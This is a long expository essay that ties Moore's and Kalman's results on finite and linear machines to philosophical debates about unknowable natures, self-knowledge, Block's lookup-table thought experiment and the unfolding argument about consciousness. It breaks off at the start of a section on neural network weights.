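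Imagine a box with one button and a display. Inside is a counter with four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each press advances the counter by one, and from 3 it goes back to 0. The display shows only whether the count is even or odd. A second box, also with a button and a display, contains a switch with two states, E and O. Each press flips the switch, and the display shows "even" for E and "odd" for O.

| Presses | State of the counter | State of the switch | Display on both boxes |
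|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | E | even |
| 1 | 1 | O | odd |
| 2 | 2 | E | even |
| 3 | 3 | O | odd |
| 4 | 0 | E | even |

We can show that the displays will never differ by pairing the counter's states 0 and 2 with the switch's state E, and 1 and 3 with O. Paired states show the same word, and a press always takes one pair to another. The counter and the switch start in paired states, so they stay paired however often we press. They are therefore equivalent machines, and 0 and 2 are equivalent states of the counter.

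This depends on what the display shows. If we replace it with a lamp that lights only in state 0, the lamp is dark in states 1, 2 and 3, but it lights after one press from state 3, two presses from state 2 and three from state 1. No two of the four states are now equivalent, and a machine with fewer than four states could not make the lamp behave this way.

### The smallest machine that would do the same

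To find the smallest machine with a given behaviour, we discard any state that the machine cannot reach from its starting state, then merge equivalent states. Merging them is safe because an input always takes equivalent states to equivalent states. If it took them to states that some later inputs could distinguish, then that input followed by the later ones would distinguish the original states. In the four-state counter, 0 merges with 2 and 1 merges with 3, which leaves the switch.

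The result is unique except for the names of its states. Suppose two machines are equivalent and we can't make either smaller by merging equivalent states. Any inputs that take the first machine to a given state take the second to an equivalent state, so we can pair their states. No state has two partners, because those partners would be equivalent to each other and we would already have merged them. Paired states have the same output, and any input takes them to states that are also paired, so the two machines differ only in the names of their states.

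The American mathematician Edward Moore proved a theorem of this kind in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), for machines that can get from any of their states to any other. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) quotes his statement that a set of machines that no single experiment can tell apart has "a unique (up to isomorphism) member with a minimal number of states", where "up to isomorphism" means apart from a renaming of the states. The theorem requires that the present state and the input together determine the next state. If the same state and input can lead to several next states, two smallest machines can behave alike without being renamings of each other.

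We can describe the states of the smallest machine that produces a given behavior without referring to its internal parts. Consider a machine that reads a binary number one digit at a time and lights a lamp whenever the number so far is divisible by three. It might have read any of infinitely many numbers, but only the remainder after division by three affects what it does next. When it reads a further digit d, the number n becomes 2n + d, so the old remainder and the new digit determine the new remainder. The lamp is lit when the remainder is 0, which distinguishes that case from the other two. If the next digit is 1, the lamp lights if the remainder was 1 but not if it was 2, so those cases differ as well. The smallest machine therefore has three states, each corresponding to a set of past inputs after which the lamp responds in the same way to any further digits.

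Kalman described a state in much the same way, as the least we need to know about a system's past to predict how that past will affect its future. A state in this sense is a role that brass wheels, electrical relays or water valves could all fill.

We can infer from the outputs that any machine that works the lamp in this way must have at least three different internal conditions, because from the same condition it would respond to the same digits in the same way. This conclusion covers only the machine's observable behaviour and a minimum number of hidden states. That is close to what Demopoulos and Friedman thought was left of a scientific theory once we replace its theoretical terms with variables. It seemed very little in their argument, but it may be useful to an engineer because it shows how much memory the box must contain.

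But we cannot infer from the outputs that the box contains the smallest machine that could produce them. A manufacturer with a stock of four-toothed wheels might well use one to show odd and even. We might prefer the two-state explanation because it is simpler, but in this case it would be wrong.

### How long an experimenter needs

So far we have assumed that we know how the box would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but an experimenter knows only how it did respond to some of them. Moore showed that if a known machine has n states, no two of them equivalent, then n − 1 successive outputs, counting the one it shows at the start, are always enough to tell any two given states apart.

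We can see why from the counter whose lamp lights only in state 0. If we group its states by their first output, we get {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The first two outputs also separate state 3, and the first three separate 1 from 2. In general, the first output must divide the states into at least two groups, since otherwise the machine would always give the same output. Each further output must divide at least one group, because if one step divides nothing, no later step will either. Since n states can form at most n groups, we finish by the (n − 1)th output. The counter has four states, so we need at most three outputs, and we need all three to distinguish 1 from 2.

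The same reasoning works for two machines if we treat them as one machine that may start in either of two states. If one has n states and the other has m, and they are not equivalent, some sequence of inputs will make their outputs differ within the first n + m − 1 outputs.

#### Why no finite experiment is enough

Moore proved that any finite experiment on an unknown machine would give the same results on some other machine that is not equivalent to it. As Vaandrager and Melse explain, if our longest test has N inputs, another machine may behave the same way for the first N inputs and differently afterwards.

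Suppose we press the button on the odd-and-even box a thousand times and the display alternates every time. The box may contain the switch, or a mechanism that alternates a thousand times and then sticks. But a mechanism that sticks must in effect count the presses, so it needs more than a thousand states. If we know that the box has at most a thousand states, a thousand presses are enough to show that the display will alternate forever. They give us 1,001 outputs, the number we need to compare a two-state machine with one of a thousand states.

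The experimenter has to get the limit on the number of states from something other than the outputs. Without that limit, they face the ordinary problem of induction, since the machine might always behave differently tomorrow. But the outputs of each unsuspected machine would reveal the difference if the experiment continued for long enough, so the problem gives us no reason to think that the inside of the box is unknowable in the way Hamilton thought substance was.

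#### Combination locks

Even with a limit, we may need more experiments than anyone could perform. Moore's example was a combination lock. A lock with a three-digit code needs only four states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to three. Until we enter the right code, we can't distinguish it from a dummy that never opens. The right three digits would show the difference, but we may have to try a thousand codes to find them. A ten-digit lock needs only eleven states but has ten billion codes.

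Engineers face this difficulty in *conformance testing*, where they check whether a closed system behaves as its specification requires. They usually assume a limit on how many more states the system has than the specification. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), this limit measures the tester's uncertainty about the system. Vaandrager and Melse point out that the number of tests grows exponentially with the limit, and that testers rarely have good reason to think it is small. One extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. In 1964, F. C. Hennie asked for practical methods that would allow for an appreciable increase in the number of states.

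Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every state of the actual system can be reached by following one of a chosen set of input sequences with at most k further inputs. The set is usually chosen to reach every state in the specification. For the turnstile, it could consist of two sequences, doing nothing and inserting one coin. The turnstile's specification has only two states, but the actual system may have up to five if k is 1, 23 if k is 3, and 3,071 if k is 10. They proved that two prominent methods of constructing tests, designed for small numbers of extra states, already detect every fault in these much larger classes of systems. Three other prominent methods do not always do so.

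This assumption is more realistic for accidental faults, since a programmer's mistake often shows up soon after some ordinary use, but it is still an assumption about the machine's internal states. If a dishonest engineer built a turnstile to open after a secret series of ten pushes and coins, it could violate the assumption when k is 3 and might pass every test.

#### When looking changes the state

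Experimenters can also erase the information they want by testing the machine. For example, a box might have a lamp, two buttons and four states, A, B, C and L. The lamp is lit only in L. The left button changes A to L and C to B, while the right button changes C to L and A to B. Neither button changes B or L.

No two of these states are equivalent. But suppose we find the lamp dark and press the left button. If the lamp stays dark, the box was in B or C at the start and is now in B either way, so we cannot find out which it was by pressing more buttons. If we press the right button first, we cannot distinguish A from B. Moore showed that machines of this kind exist, and that the difficulty disappears if we have several copies in the same state, because we can press a different button on each.

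Hamilton said that our faculties modify whatever they take in, and pressing a button does modify the state of the box. But we know what each button does. After a failed press of the left button, we know the box's present state exactly and have lost only part of its history.

### A tank and its gauge

The state of a *linear system* is a list of numbers, x, which may stand for levels, charges or speeds. If u is the input and y is the output, the system follows two equations:

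- x(t + 1) = F x(t) + G u(t)
- y(t) = H x(t)

F, G and H are matrices (tables of coefficients) that set how much each quantity contributes to another. They are single numbers when there is only one quantity of each kind. Kalman mainly studied systems that change continuously, but noted that his theorems also apply, with small modifications, to systems that change in separate time steps.

Suppose a closed tank loses half its water every hour. One turn of the tap adds b litres by the following hour, and the gauge rises by c divisions for each litre in the tank. If x(t) is the number of litres in the tank at hour t, u(t) the number of turns of the tap and y(t) the gauge reading, then x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + b u(t) and y(t) = c x(t). We start with an empty tank, turn the tap once at hour 0 and never touch it again.

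| Hour | Litres if b = 2 | Gauge if b = 2 and c = 3 | Litres if b = 6 | Gauge if b = 6 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The gauge shows 6, 3 and 1.5 in both cases, although one tank always contains three times as much water as the other. After one turn of the tap, the first reading is bc and the next is 0.5bc. Using the tap differently would not help, because each reading would still be bc multiplied by a number that depends only on when we turned the tap and by how much. With only the tap and gauge, we can therefore work out the product bc, which is 6, and the fraction of water that remains each hour, but not b and c separately. Engineers call features *identifiable* if they can be worked out from the possible observations.

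We can settle the question with an independent measurement. If we pour in one litre from a measuring jug and the gauge rises by three divisions, then c is 3, so b is 6 ÷ 3, or 2. If it rises by one division, b is 6. Although we have to look at the jug too, as a follower of Hamilton could object, we do not need to know water as it is in itself to find out whether a turn of the tap adds two litres or six.

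#### Changing the internal coordinates

If we measure the water in a single tank with b = 2 and c = 3 in thirds of a litre instead of litres, a turn of the tap adds six of the new units, and each raises the gauge by one division. These are the figures for the second tank, although we have changed only the unit.

We can do the same with any linear system. We choose an invertible matrix T, which is one whose effect we can undo with another matrix, T⁻¹, and describe the state by x′ = Tx instead of x. To keep the equations correct, we replace the coefficients as follows:

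- F′ = TFT⁻¹
- G′ = TG
- H′ = HT⁻¹

Then x′(t + 1) = TFx(t) + TGu(t) = F′x′(t) + G′u(t), and H′x′(t) = HT⁻¹Tx(t) = Hx(t) = y(t). Every output stays the same, whatever the inputs are. In the example of the tank, T is 3.

Kalman considered the state to be an abstract quantity that we cannot measure directly, whereas inputs and outputs have a concrete physical meaning. If we know nothing more about the state, the values of b and c reflect only our choice of unit. But once we take x to be litres, b = 2 and b = 6 describe different tanks, which would spill different amounts if they leaked. So the same mathematical change may relabel one machine or replace it with another, and we cannot tell which from the equations alone.

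Kalman also found that if the parts of a system may change with time, two systems can have the same response to every input even though one settles down and the other does not. The tank becomes an example if we set x′(t) = 4ᵗx(t). The hidden quantity then doubles every hour instead of halving. After our one turn of the tap it is 8, then 16, then 32. The gauge loses three quarters of its sensitivity every hour, so its coefficients at those times are 3/4, 3/16 and 3/64, and the readings are again 6, 3 and 1.5.

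We therefore cannot tell from the readings alone whether the quantity in the box is draining away or building up. We can tell if we also know that the tap, tank and gauge do not change with time. Kalman showed that the smallest unchanging systems with a given response differ only by a fixed change of coordinates, and no such change can turn a quantity that halves each hour into one that doubles.

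### Parts that nobody can drive or observe

Besides changing coordinates, we can alter the inside without altering the outputs by adding something that the tap does not affect or that the gauge does not show. Kalman proved that we can divide any linear system into four parts according to whether the input can drive them and whether the output reveals them. The examples in the table are additions to the tank.

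| Part | Can the input drive it? | Does the output reveal it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | A second tank on the same tap, with no gauge |
| B | Yes | Yes | Water in the original tank |
| C | No | No | Oil in a sealed drum |
| D | No | Yes | Rainwater in a barrel connected to the gauge |

His main theorem states that a system's response to inputs, starting from rest, determines only part B, and only up to a change of coordinates. No system smaller than B has the same response. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* works through a system with four quantities, one for each part, and only the one in B appears in the formula that connects input to output. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, Gilbert (1963) attributed a number of errors about stability to engineers overlooking the other parts.

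Whether the system starts from rest matters for part D. Suppose the barrel starts with enough rainwater to make the gauge read 10 and loses a tenth of its contents every hour. If nobody touches the tap, the gauge reads 10, then 9, then 8.1, so we can tell that something besides the tap affects it. If the barrel starts empty and it doesn't rain, we will never learn that the barrel is there.

Kalman described a simple electrical network that contains a coil, a capacitor and resistors. If its parts match in a certain way and it starts with no charge or magnetic flux, the current into the network always equals the applied voltage in his units, just as it would with a single resistor. Inside the network, the charge and the flux both change, but their effects on the current cancel.

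The hidden part of this network, part A, is the average of the coil's flux and the capacitor's charge, so it does not belong to either component alone. The voltage can drive this average, but the current does not reveal it. Part D is half the difference between the flux and the charge, which the current reveals but the voltage cannot change. The network has no part B, which the voltage could drive and the current would reveal. If somebody charges the capacitor before closing the box, a current will flow without any applied voltage, and we can tell that the box contains more than a resistor.

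Engineers sometimes add hidden parts without meaning to. Kalman built a system with four inputs and three outputs in two ways, one using eleven internal quantities and the other nine. Nine is the smallest number possible, so the first method added two that made no difference to the system's response. The properties of such extra parts depend on the method of construction, not on the response the engineer wanted.

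A machine can fail because of a part that had no effect on its output until then. Kalman considered an analog computer, which represents quantities by voltages, with one unstable part. Small disturbances grow inside this part without affecting the output, as long as the equations describing the computer hold. Eventually a voltage exceeds the range in which they hold, and the computer stops working.

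Kalman thought that his theorem and Moore's theorem about the smallest machine express the same abstract facts. Moore's condition that a machine can get from any state to any other corresponds to the requirement that inputs can drive the whole system, and telling states apart corresponds to observing the system. Both theorems show what all boxes with the same outputs have in common, but neither shows that a box contains only what its outputs require.

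### Three ways of not knowing

In these examples, we may not know what is in a box because we have only relabelled it, because part of it makes no difference to the output, or because we have done too few experiments. Each of these reasons has a counterpart in the arguments about unknowable things.

| What we do not know | Example in a machine | Philosophical counterpart | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
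| Which labels or units apply | b = 2 and c = 3, or b = 6 and c = 1 | Permuted properties | A measurement of b or c, if they describe different machines |
| Parts that make no difference to the output | State 0 or state 2 of the counter | Idle properties | A new kind of output |
| What untried inputs would do | The code of a lock | Missing senses | More experiments |

#### Relabelling and permuted properties

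In the world with four particles, we could swap the properties P and Q without any visible effect if we also swapped the laws. The tank behaves similarly. If we triple b and leave c at 3, the gauge shows 18, 9 and 4.5 instead of 6, 3 and 1.5. If we also divide c by three, the gauge shows the original readings again.

A dispositionalist will say that exchanging P and Q is like measuring the same water in thirds of a litre. Lewis would say it is like having two tanks with different amounts of water. The tank example does not decide between them, because both cases are possible. We understand the difference between two litres and six because we have other ways to measure water. Lewis's comparison would be apt if we similarly understood the difference between P and Q apart from what they do, but we do not.

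#### Hidden parts and idle properties

The counter's four-toothed wheel is like one of Lewis's idle properties because the display doesn't show whether it is at 0 or at 2. But the wheel is idle only with respect to the display. It makes a noise, wears down and adds to the weight of the box. Similarly, a compass near Kalman's network would respond to the coil. When engineers call a state unobservable, they mean that it does not affect the outputs on their list. Lewis's idle properties have no effects at all, so adding outputs to the list would never reveal them.

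A machine's internal state that has no effect on one display may have a large effect on something else. We have good evidence that such hidden states exist, because we build machines that have them and take those machines apart. But this isn't evidence for states that affect nothing, so it doesn't support the idea of an unknowable nature.

#### Too few experiments and missing senses

An experimenter who has not tried the right code is a little like someone who sees only a few sides of Hamilton's polygon, because both have more to find. But trying more codes does not give her a new sense, since she still presses the same buttons and watches the same lamp. A new sense would be more like a second gauge, which might reveal a part of the machine that no sequence of inputs had ever revealed through the lamp.

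Repeating the same experiment may not reveal more about a system's internal state. Kalman noted that an engineer who reads a system only at fixed intervals can miss part of its motion. If we photograph a pendulum exactly once per full swing, it looks still, however many photographs we take. One photograph at a different moment would show that it moves.

If we had Hamilton's ten thousand senses and unlimited time, we could discover every hidden part that has any effect and try every input. We would still not know which labels were right, if there is a right answer, and we would not detect properties that do nothing. The theory of machines defines a state by its role, so nothing in it corresponds to the bare substance, or "thing itself", that Hamilton thought would also remain unknown.

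### Opening the machine

The comparison between machines and the unknowable fails most clearly when we open the machine. We can see whether the odd-and-even box contains a four-toothed wheel or a switch. We can put a ruler in the tank and a voltmeter across the capacitor. If we find that a box's only storage is ten two-position relays, we know that it has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, a limit that no sequence of outputs could give us.

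Taking off the lid in effect gives us more outputs, such as the light that the wheel reflects and the resistance it offers to a finger. It therefore leaves the question of nature open, as finding the germ did. We do learn which mechanism produces the display, by finding differences that the display did not show. Lewis's argument concerns properties with no such further differences, so it gains no support from the fact that we cannot tell what is inside a box from one display.

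We sometimes still need the outputs after we open the box. The wheel has a position, a temperature, a colour and a few scratches, and we know the position is the one that matters because we have seen the display change with it. In Kalman's network, someone who saw the coil and capacitor would not know that the voltage cannot change the difference between flux and charge. She would have to measure both and work out how they affect the current to find that out.

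## Knowing minds, one's own and other people's

People seem to know their own minds without inferring them from their behavior. A woman with a headache does not learn that she has one by noticing that she is holding her forehead. If we know anything as it is in itself, we might expect it to be our own minds. But Hamilton thought that whatever has the headache is as unknown as the substance of an orange. He cited Augustine, who wrote that the mind knows itself by knowing that it lives, remembers, understands and wills.

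### Mansel on the conscious self

Mansel defended Hamilton's view of matter but rejected his view of the mind. In *Metaphysics or the Philosophy of Consciousness Phenomenal and Real*, he argued that we can always ask whether a material thing resembles our perception of it, because the thing may exist when nobody is conscious of it. He thought we could not ask this about the self. "My consciousness does not prove my existence, because it is my existence," he wrote. He allowed that an unconscious substratum might be a soul in some sense, but said it would no more be himself than a limb amputated ten years earlier.

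He argued that a person conscious only of a succession of ideas could never know that the ideas were hers. There would be only separate ideas, each conscious of itself. She could not infer a self from them either, because someone must already exist to make the inference.

A follower of Hume could reply that one of the ideas in the series may be the thought that the others are "mine". Mill took roughly this view, but he had trouble accounting for memory, which suggests that Mansel had found a real difficulty. Mansel's solution is more modest than it sounds, because he agreed that we cannot observe the self apart from its states and denied that we can prove it to be simple or immortal. He added to Hamilton's list of mental states only that we are aware of them as belonging to one continuing subject.

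Dreamless sleep is a problem for Mansel, because if consciousness constitutes a person, nobody exists during it. He mentioned several eminent writers who believed that we dream all night and forget most of it. But a patient who wakes from a general anaesthetic still knows French and remembers her childhood, and something must have preserved this knowledge while she was unconscious. So either a person is more than her consciousness, or much of what we call her mind is not part of her.

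### Russell on the quality of experience

Russell thought we know only the structure of the unperceived world, but he made an exception for our own experiences. When a woman looks at an orange, a chain of events runs from the fruit through her eye and into her brain, ending in the percept. Russell located events by their causes and effects, so he placed the percept in her head, among the events that make up her brain. On this view, the color she experiences is part of the intrinsic character of a physical event. A surgeon looking at her brain would not see that color, but he would know the event only by its effects on him.

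If Russell is right, the relativity of knowledge does not hold for the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a form of Hindu mysticism as a distant forerunner of his view. According to this mysticism, the senses cannot reach the ultimate reality, Brahman, but we can grasp it by introspection because our inmost nature is identical to it. Russell claimed much less, holding that experience acquaints us only with events in our own brains.

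Even so, having an experience may not tell us what the experience is. Majeed calls the thesis that it does "revelation", and Lewis's possible exception to humility depended on it. An untrained listener, for example, may hear a chord as a single sound and learn to pick out its three notes only later. If the notes were already part of what she heard, she had the experience without knowing what it was made of.

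A headache that feels painful does seem to be painful, and a defender of revelation may say that this makes feelings different. But painfulness may not be the headache's whole nature. Russell could not accept full revelation, because if a headache is an event in the brain, it presumably involves many nerve cells, and nobody learns this by having one. He needs only the weaker claim that experience reveals one intrinsic feature of the event, how it feels. Even this would be false if the way yellow looks consisted only in its likeness to other colours and its effects on what we think and do, because experience would then have acquainted us with another role.

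### Reasons and causes of our choices

Mansel claimed that we know more about ourselves than how things feel. He counted free agency as essential to a person, and said that we are immediately conscious that earlier events do not coerce our choices. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to assume, with no grounds, that something beyond consciousness determines us without our knowing it.

Psychologists have since found influences that people are unaware of. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described several in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had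 affected them when the experimenters suggested that it might have.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorising a relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

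Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements. They thought people explain their choices from common beliefs about what usually causes such choices. As evidence, they reported that for some of the experiments, outsiders who had only been told about them gave much the same explanations as the participants. They did not deny that people know what they are feeling, attending to or planning.

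Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants often could not have detected the influence, because each experienced only one version of the experiment. With the word pairs, for example, if 20 students in every 100 gave the expected answer after learning the relevant pair, and 10 would have given it anyway, about half of those who denied any influence may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson had shown a difference between groups, from which we cannot tell what caused any particular answer.

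Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far. Position would then have mattered only because it determined the order of inspection, and the shoppers could truthfully say that it was not among their reasons. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when they are asked and what they are asked. People who think aloud while solving a problem can report fairly accurately what they are attending to, but people asked afterwards why they did something may have to guess.

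These criticisms limit Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, but they do not make Mansel's argument sound. A shopper may correctly report her comparison of four identical pairs of stockings and still not know why it led her to choose the last. The experiment does not show that her choice was unfree, because a cause can influence a choice without coercing it. But if causes can affect our choices without our noticing, our failure to notice any coercion is poor evidence that there is none.

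### The argument from analogy

We cannot feel other people's headaches, but Mill explained in the *Examination* how we come to believe in them. In his own case, he found that a change in his body is regularly followed by a feeling, and the feeling by behaviour, as when he burns his hand, feels pain and cries out. When another person burns her hand and cries out, he observes the burn and the cry but not the pain. He infers that she feels pain because her body is like his and she behaves as pain makes him behave.

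The usual objection is that Mill generalises from a single case. He could reply that he has observed the sequence thousands of times, but all of those observations were of himself, and watching one clock for years does not show that every clock contains a spring. A better reply is that other people have the same kinds of nerves and organs, and describe their pains in detail without having learned about pain from him. It would be surprising if these things accompanied feelings only in his case.

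A behaviourist does not need this inference. Usher, Negro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of behaviourism in *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023). Methodological behaviourists want psychology to study only what everyone can observe. Logical behaviourists make the stronger claim that having a headache just is being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as groaning or asking for aspirin. On this view, there is no hidden feeling for Mill to infer, just as a dispositionalist holds that there is nothing behind a particle's power to attract.

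But a headache does not produce any fixed behaviour. A woman who has one will not ask for aspirin if she thinks it is poison, and she may say nothing if she wants to seem brave. To say how she would behave, we have to mention her beliefs and desires. Functionalists therefore define a mental state by its causal relations to other mental states as well as to stimuli and behaviour. On this definition, what happens in a person between a question and an answer matters, even if it does not change the answer.

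### Block's conversation machine

The American philosopher Ned Block devised an example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that it does matter. A judge types messages for an hour to somebody or something in another room. Before the test, programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and stored the list in a machine. When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends back the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and sends back the fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

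The example does not depend on anyone's building such a machine, and nobody could. If every line had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10⁴⁰ conversations of forty lines. For that hour, the machine is observationally equivalent to an intelligent speaker, yet it only looks up lines. Block thought that the only intelligence on display was the programmers'. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, and called this view *psychologism*. Usher and colleagues report that functionalists have accepted the example, because a speaker who remembers, infers and weighs reasons uses a different procedure from a machine that searches a table.

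The example refutes the claim that intelligence is nothing more than a disposition to give sensible answers. It gives us hardly any reason to doubt that the people we talk to are intelligent, since we know no head could contain the table. It also shows that what we can infer from behaviour depends on what we know about its source. We take a cry as evidence of pain, but not if we learn it came from a loudspeaker.

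### The unfolding argument

A more recent dispute concerns theories that explain consciousness by how the parts of a brain are connected. According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, signals that pass forward from the eyes through the visual areas produce no conscious experience by themselves. A person sees consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory assigns a system a number, Φ, which measures roughly how much the whole system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its separate parts do. A *feedforward* network, in which signals never return to a part they have left, has a Φ of zero, so the theory implies that it is not conscious.

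The difficulty is that a feedforward network can produce the same outputs as one with feedback. Suppose a single unit receives a number at each step and adds it to half its previous value. We can replace it with a chain of three units, each adding its input to half the value of the unit before it.

| Step | Input | One unit with feedback | Chain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | First unit: 4 |
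| 2 | 2 | 2 + half of 4 = 4 | Second unit: 2 + half of 4 = 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + half of 4 = 3 | Third unit: 1 + half of 4 = 3 |

The results agree for any three inputs, although no unit in the chain ever affects itself. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) explains that we can unfold any such network this way by copying all its units and connections once per time step. A run of a thousand steps therefore needs a thousand layers. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) points out that some unfolded networks would be too large to be realistic.

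Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used this result against both theories. They argued from four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that are based on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
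3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. We cannot assume in advance that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because we are trying to find out which activity does.

A theorist who accepts that the feedforward copy may be conscious gives up the claim that consciousness requires feedback. If she denies that it is conscious, nothing in its behaviour or reports could show that she is right. Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories that require feedback for consciousness are either false or outside science.

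They imagined a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the patient still says she enjoys the sound of the rain. They also showed how to give a network a high Φ without changing what it does, by adding a part with feedback and then another part that cancels its effect. According to integrated information theory, a network built this way might report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

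Defenders of integrated information theory do not dispute that such copies are possible in principle. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of the theory, had already called the result "rather startling" and concluded that there can be no ultimate behavioural test for consciousness.

#### Whether the argument proves too much

Usher and colleagues object that the same reasoning would rule out functionalist theories, which Doerig and colleagues wanted to keep. Different procedures can produce the same behaviour, just as different networks can carry out the same procedure. For example, a program could add seven, or any other number, to a value and then subtract it without changing its results. Block's table is a more serious case. According to global workspace theory, a mental content is conscious when it is made available to many other processes in the brain. A large enough table could match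 the behaviour of a brain with such a workspace without making any content available in this way.

In a reply that Usher and colleagues quote, the defenders of the unfolding argument say that if we define the workspace by its function, the lookup table has one too. But a lookup table does not make information available to several processes, so it has a workspace only if "function" means just the relation of inputs to outputs. If the defenders mean that, they have turned functionalism into behaviourism. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that only functionalist theories are scientific.

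Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, accepts that the argument extends this far but draws a different conclusion. For any behaviour a program can produce, there is a shortest program that produces it, and we can imagine substituting that program for the actual one. If what a theory implies about consciousness then changes while the behaviour stays the same, Hoel counts the theory as false. If what it implies could never change, the theory depends only on behaviour and is trivial, because no report or action could contradict it. He thinks a theory based on continual learning can avoid both results.

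It is not clear that learning helps. Block's machine chooses each line by looking up the whole conversation so far, so a larger table could match everything a learner does over any fixed period. Hoel also argues that no testable theory could count present language models as conscious, and concludes that they are not. But a claim may be true even if we cannot test it, such as a claim about how many oranges ripened in Sicily in 1700.

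#### Evidence from our own case

The other main reply concerns the use of internal measurements. Usher and colleagues argue that we trust a person's reports only if we have no reason to suspect that she is lying, the path from her experience to her speech is intact, and she resembles us in relevant ways, such as in brain structure. The feedforward copy fails the last condition. This argument adds anatomical detail to Mill's. The copy behaves as Mill does but lacks a body like his, so the analogy gives less support to the belief that it has feelings.

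They deny that this is circular, because researchers can test on themselves whether feedback matters. A scientist could use magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback in part of her own brain and see whether her experience changes. They add that the human cerebellum, which works largely without feedback, seems to have no particular role in consciousness.

Such experiments could show that human consciousness depends on feedback, but it would be harder to show that feedback matters apart from the work it does. When the scientist disrupts feedback, she also disrupts that work. To separate the two, she would need something like the implant, which does the same work without feedback. But then she would sincerely report that nothing had changed, and she would remember her earlier experiences as being just like her present ones. She could not tell if her experience had faded, so first-person evidence could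 not settle whether feedback itself matters.

Integrated information theory starts from supposedly self-evident features of experience, such as its unity, which we know of partly through people's reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if the theory is true, consciousness has no effect on what anyone reports, so we cannot trust those reports. This seems too strong. A loudspeaker can emit a cry that no pain caused, but pain can still make people cry out. Similarly, a defender can say that in human brains, the processes that constitute experience also produce the reports.

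#### The second premise and the current debate

Some critics doubt that the two kinds of network are equivalent. *Time consciousness* objects that the argument treats experience as a series of separate moments, with an input at one time and an output at another. A talk abstract listed by World Wide suggests that the equivalence may hold only for fixed input-output relations, and not for patterns over time or for how a network reacts to interference. Hoel cites a proof that a fixed feedforward network cannot always replace one whose connections change as it learns. These points matter for real brains, which do not run in steps. But the defenders would still need to explain why a copy that closely matched a brain over an hour would not raise the same problem.

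The dispute also depends on what counts as a function. Doerig and colleagues treat feedback as a detail of how a brain does its work, whereas *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classes recurrent processing theory as functionalist, because it counts the pattern of causes within a system as part of what the system computes. Neither classification settles whether the feedforward copy is conscious. The same work describes another difficulty for recurrent processing theory. Feedback is common throughout the brain, including in circuits that have nothing to do with consciousness, so the theory must specify which kind of feedback matters.

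Integrated information theory also remains hard to test for a more practical reason. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has ever computed it for one. Researchers have measured only stand-ins for it. In the best-known experiments, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is. The response is reliably more varied in people who are awake than in people in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. Barrett and colleagues note that this result agrees with the theory but also with weaker versions of it, and arguably with global workspace theory.

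Doctors have used this measure to assess brain-injured patients who may be conscious but unable to speak or move. The unfolding argument does not undermine this use. Doerig and colleagues accept that such measures may work in humans, because a brain small enough to fit inside a skull may need feedback to do what it does when we are awake. The doctors rely on the patient's brain being similar to those of people who can say whether they were conscious, though a severe injury may reduce this similarity.

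## Neural networks: what outputs, internal measurements and self-reports each establish

Researchers who study an artificial neural network can record everything in it, whereas doctors who assess a brain-injured patient have only a coarse measure of what billions of cells are doing. A neural network is a calculation that many simple units carry out in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes on a number, its *activation*. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. A *language model* is a very large network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one word or fragment at a time.

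### What the outputs leave open

Some changes to a network's weights never affect its outputs. Suppose a layer between the input and the output has ten units. If we rearrange them and move each unit's weights along with it, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order and gets the same sum. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and we cannot tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

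We can also change the weights. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative numbers into 0. The table compares two such units. One has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 8, and the other has weights of 4 and 2.

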